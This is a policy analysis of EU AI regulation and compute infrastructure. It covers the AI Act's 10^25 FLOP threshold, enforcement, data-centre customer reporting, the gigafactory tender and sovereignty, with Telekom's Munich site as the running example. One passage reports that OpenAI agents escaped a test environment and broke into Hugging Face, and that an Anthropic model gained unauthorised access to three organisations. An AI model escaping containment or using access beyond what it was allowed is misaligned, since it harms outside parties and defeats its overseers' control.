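France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own developers, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission was then planning to update the threshold, which it can do by delegated act, without new legislation. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) summarises six reports on regulating general-purpose models that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025. The reports covered the compute thresholds,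 safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the Act's compute threshold. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends Article 50 and then Article 56, skipping Article 51, which sets the threshold. In April 2026, the Commission's FAQ still gave thresholds of 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP.

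Critics object to using training compute as the measure, as well as to where the threshold is set. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, so a model under the threshold can now outperform one that was over it in 2023. Distillation further weakens the link between compute and ability, because the compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards the smaller model's total. Reinforcement learning does count, but it may not add as much ability per FLOP as pretraining, or the same kind of ability. Many models also perform better when they calculate for longer before answering, and the training total excludes this inference compute. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

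Belfield defends the threshold by arguing that regulators need a figure they can use before a model exists. They often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. Developers, however, know beforehand how much compute they plan to use. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so the rule affects almost no one else. A model that crosses the threshold faces closer scrutiny rather than a ban, and that scrutiny may show that it is harmless.

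This defence works better for a low threshold than for a high one. If a harmless model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its developer has to notify the Commission, make its case and meet the extra duties in the meantime. If a dangerous model falls below a higher threshold, the Commission has to notice and designate it, which requires staff who can test models. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A single training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole Munich site for more than four months, so raising the threshold tenfold would free almost any model trained there from the presumption. That would suit German developers, but it would be safer once the Commission can find risky models by other means.

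### The duties follow the market

The Act places these duties on the provider, which develops a model or has one developed and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They therefore don't fall on Telekom as the owner of the chips. Telekom would become a provider if it released a model of its own, but not by renting out servers. Article 55 could still affect Telekom indirectly, because a developer of a systemic-risk model has to protect the infrastructure the model runs on and would need Telekom's help to do so in Munich.

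The Act also applies regardless of where a model was trained. A model trained in Texas is covered once its developer offers it to customers in Munich, and a developer from outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative in the EU before doing so. Even a developer that sells only outside the EU can become responsible if another company builds its model into a product for the EU market, unless the developer has clearly excluded such use. A model trained in Munich and sold only in America would generally not be covered. The EU's legal power over frontier developers therefore comes from its customers, and hosting more chips would not increase it.

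The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, request changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the department in charge, is to get "adequate resources", but the normal budget procedure will determine the amount.

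The first test concerns two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

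Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It reached this stage without needing a European data centre.

It may lack the legal basis to go further. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model reaches the market or enters service. Some lawyers conclude that the Act covers neither incident. Stanciuc's account gives the opposing view that the incidents could count as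 a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Whether the exemption applies depends largely on which models the agents were using. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main pretraining run through all later development by the same company. If the companies were already selling those models in the EU, the tests came after market release and the exemption should not apply. If the models were unreleased, the Commission has a harder case. It can argue that Article 52 already requires notice before training ends, so the Act must cover some work before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the exemption also ends when a company deploys a system internally. On that reading, the Act could cover an agent that staff use for daily work, but a pure test would still be exempt.

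Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term cyber risk comes from how companies contain and deploy models, and that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release. If the exemption covers escapes from a test environment, the Act is weakest in the setting where the summer's incidents happened.

### Should data centres report their customers?

An operator such as Telekom knows who rents its GPUs, how many and for how long, and it can switch them off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes on this basis that cloud companies secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. A 2023 American executive order had already called for reports on large training runs and on foreign customers of American clouds, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

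Belfield would go further by adding regular usage reports from the largest data centres and, eventually, inspections. In one method he describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run. This would protect customers' secrets because the auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating.

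Under a simpler rule, Telekom would report every customer that books more than about 3.1 million B200 hours, which is what 10^25 FLOP takes at 40 percent efficiency. Telekom could do this without looking at any data, and the Soofi S run, at 253,000 hours, would stay far below the limit. But 350 B200s that answer chatbot requests for a year use about as many hours. To distinguish this from training, Telekom would have to examine how the chips communicate, which would bring it closer to the trade secrets that its industrial customers want to protect.

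A developer could also evade the rule by splitting its work among several providers or by owning its data centre, as SpaceXAI does. Belfield expects compliance to cost little compared with a frontier training run. That is a fair point about developers, but Telekom would have to pay for a reporting system that might never record such a run.

The location of the chips matters for this kind of oversight, unlike for the duties on model providers. The EU could easily impose a reporting duty on a data centre in Munich, but would struggle to impose one on a data centre in Abilene. It would learn little from the reports while most frontier training takes place outside Europe, but more if European sites grew. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would be a natural place for the duty. The American licensing rule for rentals to Chinese companies already moves operators towards such oversight, because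 they must first know who their customers are.

The EU's planned gigafactories will have stricter terms than Munich. Their operators must screen end-users, including those who come through a hyperscaler (a large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft) that rents capacity at the site. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's tender also requires them to keep operational data inside the EU and to be led by a coordinator under European control. These sovereignty terms are mainly meant to prevent foreign governments and companies from gaining access. They are conditions of a contract, so they will bind the winning consortia but not a private site like Telekom's.

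## The EU gigafactory tender and the dispute over European compute strategy

Munich is a large AI site by European standards. JUPITER in Jülich is slightly larger, at about 24,000 H100-equivalents, and private companies have announced even larger sites. Alice Recoque, a second European machine of JUPITER's class, is due in France in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

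Mistral, the French model developer, announced in June 2025 that it would install 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips south of Paris, equivalent to at least 41,000 H100s. In October 2025 Nscale, a British cloud company, agreed to supply Microsoft with 12,600 B300-class GPUs in Sines, on the Portuguese coast (about 29,000 H100-equivalents), and about 52,000 in Narvik, in northern Norway (about 120,000 H100-equivalents). These are announced totals, and companies often install fewer chips than they announce, or install them later.

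The Sines and Narvik chips would be in Europe, but an American company would decide what runs on them, whereas a German company chooses the customers in Munich. Any figure for "European compute" therefore depends on whether "European" refers to where the machines are or who controls them.

Even the higher estimate of Europe's share of AI computing capacity is small. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in their database of AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which left about 10 percent for Europe and the rest of the world combined. The database covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers. It also sorted them by location rather than by who controlled them, so the share that Europeans controlled was smaller still.

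The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to increase capacity. In April 2025 the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Tripling it would mean growth of 17 to 25 percent a year across all data centres, while the power of the largest single AI site has been doubling every ten months.

### What the EU is buying

The gigafactory tender, which opened on 30 July 2026, is the EU's main attempt to get much larger AI sites. A consortium builds and runs each site, and the EU and one or more member states buy computing time from it over five years. The EU will not own the sites. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking estimates that each will cost at least €4 to 5 billion.

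| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for the expansion, per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
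| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The first-phase sums add up to €1 billion, the only EU money that is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on. Member states must at least match whatever the EU pays. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) puts the available funding at nearly €10 billion, which includes the states' share and the money not yet approved. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, counts only about €1 billion as committed.

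A second limit could reduce the payments further, because the EU may pay no more than 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Under earlier guidance from EuroHPC JU, equipment includes chips, memory, storage, networking, racks and their cooling, but not the building. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would need equipment worth €5.9 billion, more than the estimated €4 to 5 billion for an entire gigafactory.

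The cap could also affect the first phase. If Telekom is buying about 5,000 B300s for €250 million in its Munich expansion, each costs about €50,000 with its supporting infrastructure. A large site would need some 13,000 of them to reach 40,000 H100-equivalents on the tender's index, at a cost of about €660 million. At 17%, the cap would be roughly €110 million, little more than half the advertised €200 million. A consortium would have to build well beyond the minimum to receive the full amount.

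On the same index, the expanded Munich site would have about 34,500 H100-equivalents if half of its original GPUs are B200s. That is enough for the opening phase of a medium gigafactory. But the site has 20 megawatts and its building is full, so it could not grow to the 120 megawatts the second phase requires.

All seven gigafactories together would open with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents and grow to at least 600,000. The index overstates their capacity relative to American sites because it counts 4-bit arithmetic. If the consortia used B200s, 600,000 on the index would be about 430,000 at 16 bits, or 42 percent of what Abilene alone had in November 2026. Consortia may build more than the minimum, but the EU's maximum payment stays the same.

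The gigafactories would also arrive late. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gave early 2027 as the date for selecting the winners, who then have up to 18 months to open their sites. The first large sites could start in the second half of 2028. The expansion cannot begin until money from the next budget is available, and may take another year.

### Who wants to build them

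The original deadline for all bids was 12 November. In October the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking moved it to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed the delay to a lack of bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, since three weeks remained and companies tend to submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the medium-site deadline again, to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit funds. EuroHPC's guidance had called for those commitments before the tender opened, so at least some governments were late.

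By early December, several groups had announced plans, though an announcement does not prove that a group submitted a bid:

- Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. Under the tender, at least one of the sites would have to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents by itself.
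- The Spanish group includes Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander and the Catalan government, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the project won approval in November, as Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reported.
- Portugal planned a bid for Sines with up to €200 million of public money, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).
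- Polarise (2026), Telekom's partner in Munich, said in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium.

In Germany, Vodafone and the hosting company Ionos left a consortium led by the builder Hochtief, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026). State funding looks limited beyond the first phase. Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for the first phase and that Spain had secured another €50 million for the second. If a large site drew the full €800 million from the EU for its expansion, member states would have to contribute at least as much.

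It is unclear whether Telekom bid. On 9 November, 24 days before the deadline for large sites, it had not decided whether to invest. It could still bid for a medium site until February.

### Höttges's objections

Tim Höttges, Telekom's chief executive, explained that hesitation at the press conference where he announced the Munich expansion. He said that a gigafactory could reach hundreds of megawatts and that neither land nor electricity was the obstacle. According to Bernhard, Höttges complained that the tender guaranteed too little use, reserved too much capacity for the public sector and could not be financed on its current terms.

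Höttges said that Telekom had originally expected guaranteed use of 30 to 35 percent, but that this applied only to the computing components, so the real figure was 10 to 15 percent at most. The first range matches the tender, because public buyers cover 34 percent of the equipment cost if the EU pays 17 percent and the states match it. But an operator must also recover the cost of the building, electricity, staff and loans. Public buyers would cover 10 to 15 percent of the operator's total costs if equipment makes up 29 to 44 percent of that total. That share is plausible, although Telekom has not published its calculation.

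This is a share of revenue, however, and the share of computing time could be higher. The tender calls for the volume discounts that large, long-term customers usually get. If the public buyers pay less per hour than others, the same money buys them more hours, which would keep the machines busier without earning the operator more.

His second complaint is harder to reconcile with the tender. Höttges said that operators must keep 60 percent of capacity available for the public sector, which would leave expensive machines idle. The specifications do contain a 60 percent figure, but it is the share of the time authorities buy at large sites that goes to hardware access and managed tools for developers. The other 40 percent goes to ready-made AI services, and the split at medium sites is 50–50. The provisions on the two lots and the budget do not reserve 60 percent of capacity for public use,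 and they limit the public sector to the role of "anchor customer" in a mainly commercial business.

Höttges may have had another clause in the contract documents in mind, or he may have read the 60 percent as a share of the whole site. If he is right, the terms are very bad for operators, who would have to hold 60 percent of the site ready while being paid for 10 to 15 percent. A softer obligation could also cause some idle time. For exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model, the operator only has to make its best efforts to give public users one undivided block of machines, and the timing is subject to mutual agreement.

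The third complaint, that Telekom's investors could not finance the project on these terms, has some support in the specifications. A bidder must submit a binding roadmap to 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the EU commits money only to the first phase. The twelve months allowed for the expansion start only when the additional funds are available, which reduces the risk. Even so, a bank deciding on a loan in 2027 could count on only the first-phase payments.

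Höttges also had a commercial reason to complain, since Telekom would benefit if the EU improved its terms. He was open about this, saying that Germany needed one or more gigafactories but that Telekom did not necessarily need one and would build it only if it could make money.

### Munich as evidence of demand

Telekom's experience in Munich seems to contradict his caution. The company filled a site there within nine months without a guaranteed public customer like the one in the gigafactory model, and it says it could fill several more floors. The filled site is better evidence of demand than a survey or forecast because customers signed contracts.

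But part of the demand came from the state-funded SOOFI project, for which T-Systems set aside about a tenth of the site's GPUs, or a fifth of the B200s if those make up half of the total. Telekom has also not published its prices, so outsiders cannot tell whether a full site is profitable.

The difference in scale matters more. Munich's success is a good argument for building another site of similar size, but a weaker one for a site ten times larger. The seven gigafactories would open with 7 to 11 times the capacity of Munich's first stage on the tender's index, and would eventually have 19 to 31 times as much. Siemens and Daimler Truck can help keep 10,000 GPUs in use, but that does not show that European industry would use hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents.

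Hyperscalers could close the gap. The tender allows them to rent capacity as anchor customers, and they are among the few companies that could take tens of thousands of chips at once. An operator worried about idle machines would welcome Microsoft as a customer, but relying on Microsoft would weaken the case for calling the site sovereign.

### What should Europe build for?

The dispute about demand is partly about what the compute should be used for. One group wants Europe to train its own frontier models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in 2025 that "a European AI is essential for our future independence" and presented the gigafactories as one means of developing it. That same year, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI", a joint European institution that would pool money and researchers to develop trustworthy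 advanced AI. It argues that no European country can afford this alone, and that without frontier developers Europe has little influence over how the technology develops.

The planned gigafactories are too small for that goal. A completed large site with about 31,000 B200s could perform 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent efficiency, if a single developer had all of it. Abilene could already do about 14 times as much in November 2026. The public buyers would have only perhaps a tenth to a third of the site, enough to train a model above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not one that competes with the best American models. A CERN for AI would need to put its money into one place, but the EU intends to spread seven sites across at least seven member states.

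Bertin Martens, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that public investment could not keep up with the rising cost of frontier models, and that Europe could prosper below the frontier by using AI to make its economy more productive. The Munich site fits this strategy well, because its customers mostly simulate products, train robots or run finished models. However, a company that builds on someone else's model can lose access to it. Open-weight models reduce that risk as long as their developers keep releasing good ones, but Europe does not control whether they do.

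The Berlin think tank interface argued in 2025 that the EU should work out who would use the gigafactories, and for what, before deciding what to build. Höttges takes a similar view for commercial reasons. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public contribution as "guaranteed demand" and questions whether the programme will deliver the sovereignty von der Leyen promised.

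However, a strict rule of building only for proven demand would also have ruled out the Munich data centre, since customers had taken only about a third of its capacity when it opened. Building in stages is a reasonable compromise, and the tender's two phases allow for it, but even the first stage of a large gigafactory is bigger than the entire Munich facility.

A fourth option is to rely on allies. Haydn Belfield, who defends the AI Act's compute threshold, has also proposed an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. Europe would gain access to far more compute than it could build, and there would be one less race between friendly countries. But the United States can change its mind, as Anthropic's customers in allied countries learned from the American export directive of June 2026. An alliance would need binding guarantees of access to be a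 safe substitute for European machines.

Of these commentators, only Höttges discussed both Munich and the gigafactories. The think tanks and Belfield discuss European or allied compute in general, and most wrote before the Munich site opened, so their arguments apply to it only by extension. A private site of this size that pays for itself fits three of the four strategies but contributes little to the first.

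### How sovereign is "sovereign"?

Telekom markets its Munich cloud as sovereign, and the EU describes the gigafactories the same way. The tender defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to "master key technologies" and keep autonomous control of the site. Both projects only partly meet that definition.

| | Munich | Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Germany | EU member states |
| Operator | T-Systems, with Polarise | A host established in the EU and a coordinator under European control |
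| Jurisdiction | German and EU law | EU law for core operations; hyperscaler customers may be exempt from the sovereignty terms |
| Cloud software | T-Systems and SAP, with Nvidia software underneath | European software to be running within four years of opening |
| Chips | Nvidia; Sparxity chips planned | Any supplier; European chips encouraged but optional |
| Export licences | Subject to American rules | Subject to American rules for American chips |

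The Industrial AI Cloud's strongest points are its location and operation. T-Systems could keep the Munich servers running if a foreign government ordered its own cloud companies to cut off German customers. Jurisdiction is a little less secure because Telekom is the majority owner of T-Mobile US, which gives American authorities some leverage over Telekom even if the data stays in Munich.

The main weakness of the gigafactory sovereignty rules is the exemption for hyperscalers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking lets an anchor customer, such as an American cloud company, run its part of the site independently. Apart from user screening, the customer's services need not meet the sovereignty conditions that bind the operator. The rules also do not limit how much of the site such customers can rent. If public buyers take a third or less, most of a gigafactory could serve American cloud companies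 while the building, power supply and coordinator remained European.

One argument for this exemption is that hyperscalers bring reliable income, and a bankrupt site would contribute nothing to sovereignty. The tender also expects operators to broaden their customer base over time. But a later move to European customers should be secured before the hyperscalers sign, because a vague promise to broaden the customer base would be hard to enforce against a customer that provides most of the revenue.

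Europe depends on foreign suppliers most heavily for chips. The EU has letters of intent with American chipmakers, and the tender measures a site's size in Nvidia H100s. The Sparxity processors planned for Munich would be a first step towards a European alternative. They would have to run customers' existing software, most of which was written for Nvidia, before they could replace any of the GPUs Telekom is selling. A chip designed in Dresden may also be manufactured outside Europe.

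American export policy has already treated EU countries unequally. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that exempted Germany, Finland and Spain from limits on advanced AI chips but capped sales to others, including Portugal, Estonia and Latvia, which all now feature in gigafactory plans. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, but a later administration could introduce a similar one.

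Such a rule would stop Telekom from replacing or adding to the chips in Munich, but those already installed could keep running. At the current pace of progress, a site without new chips falls far behind within a few years. European ownership therefore protects the current service much better than the next expansion.
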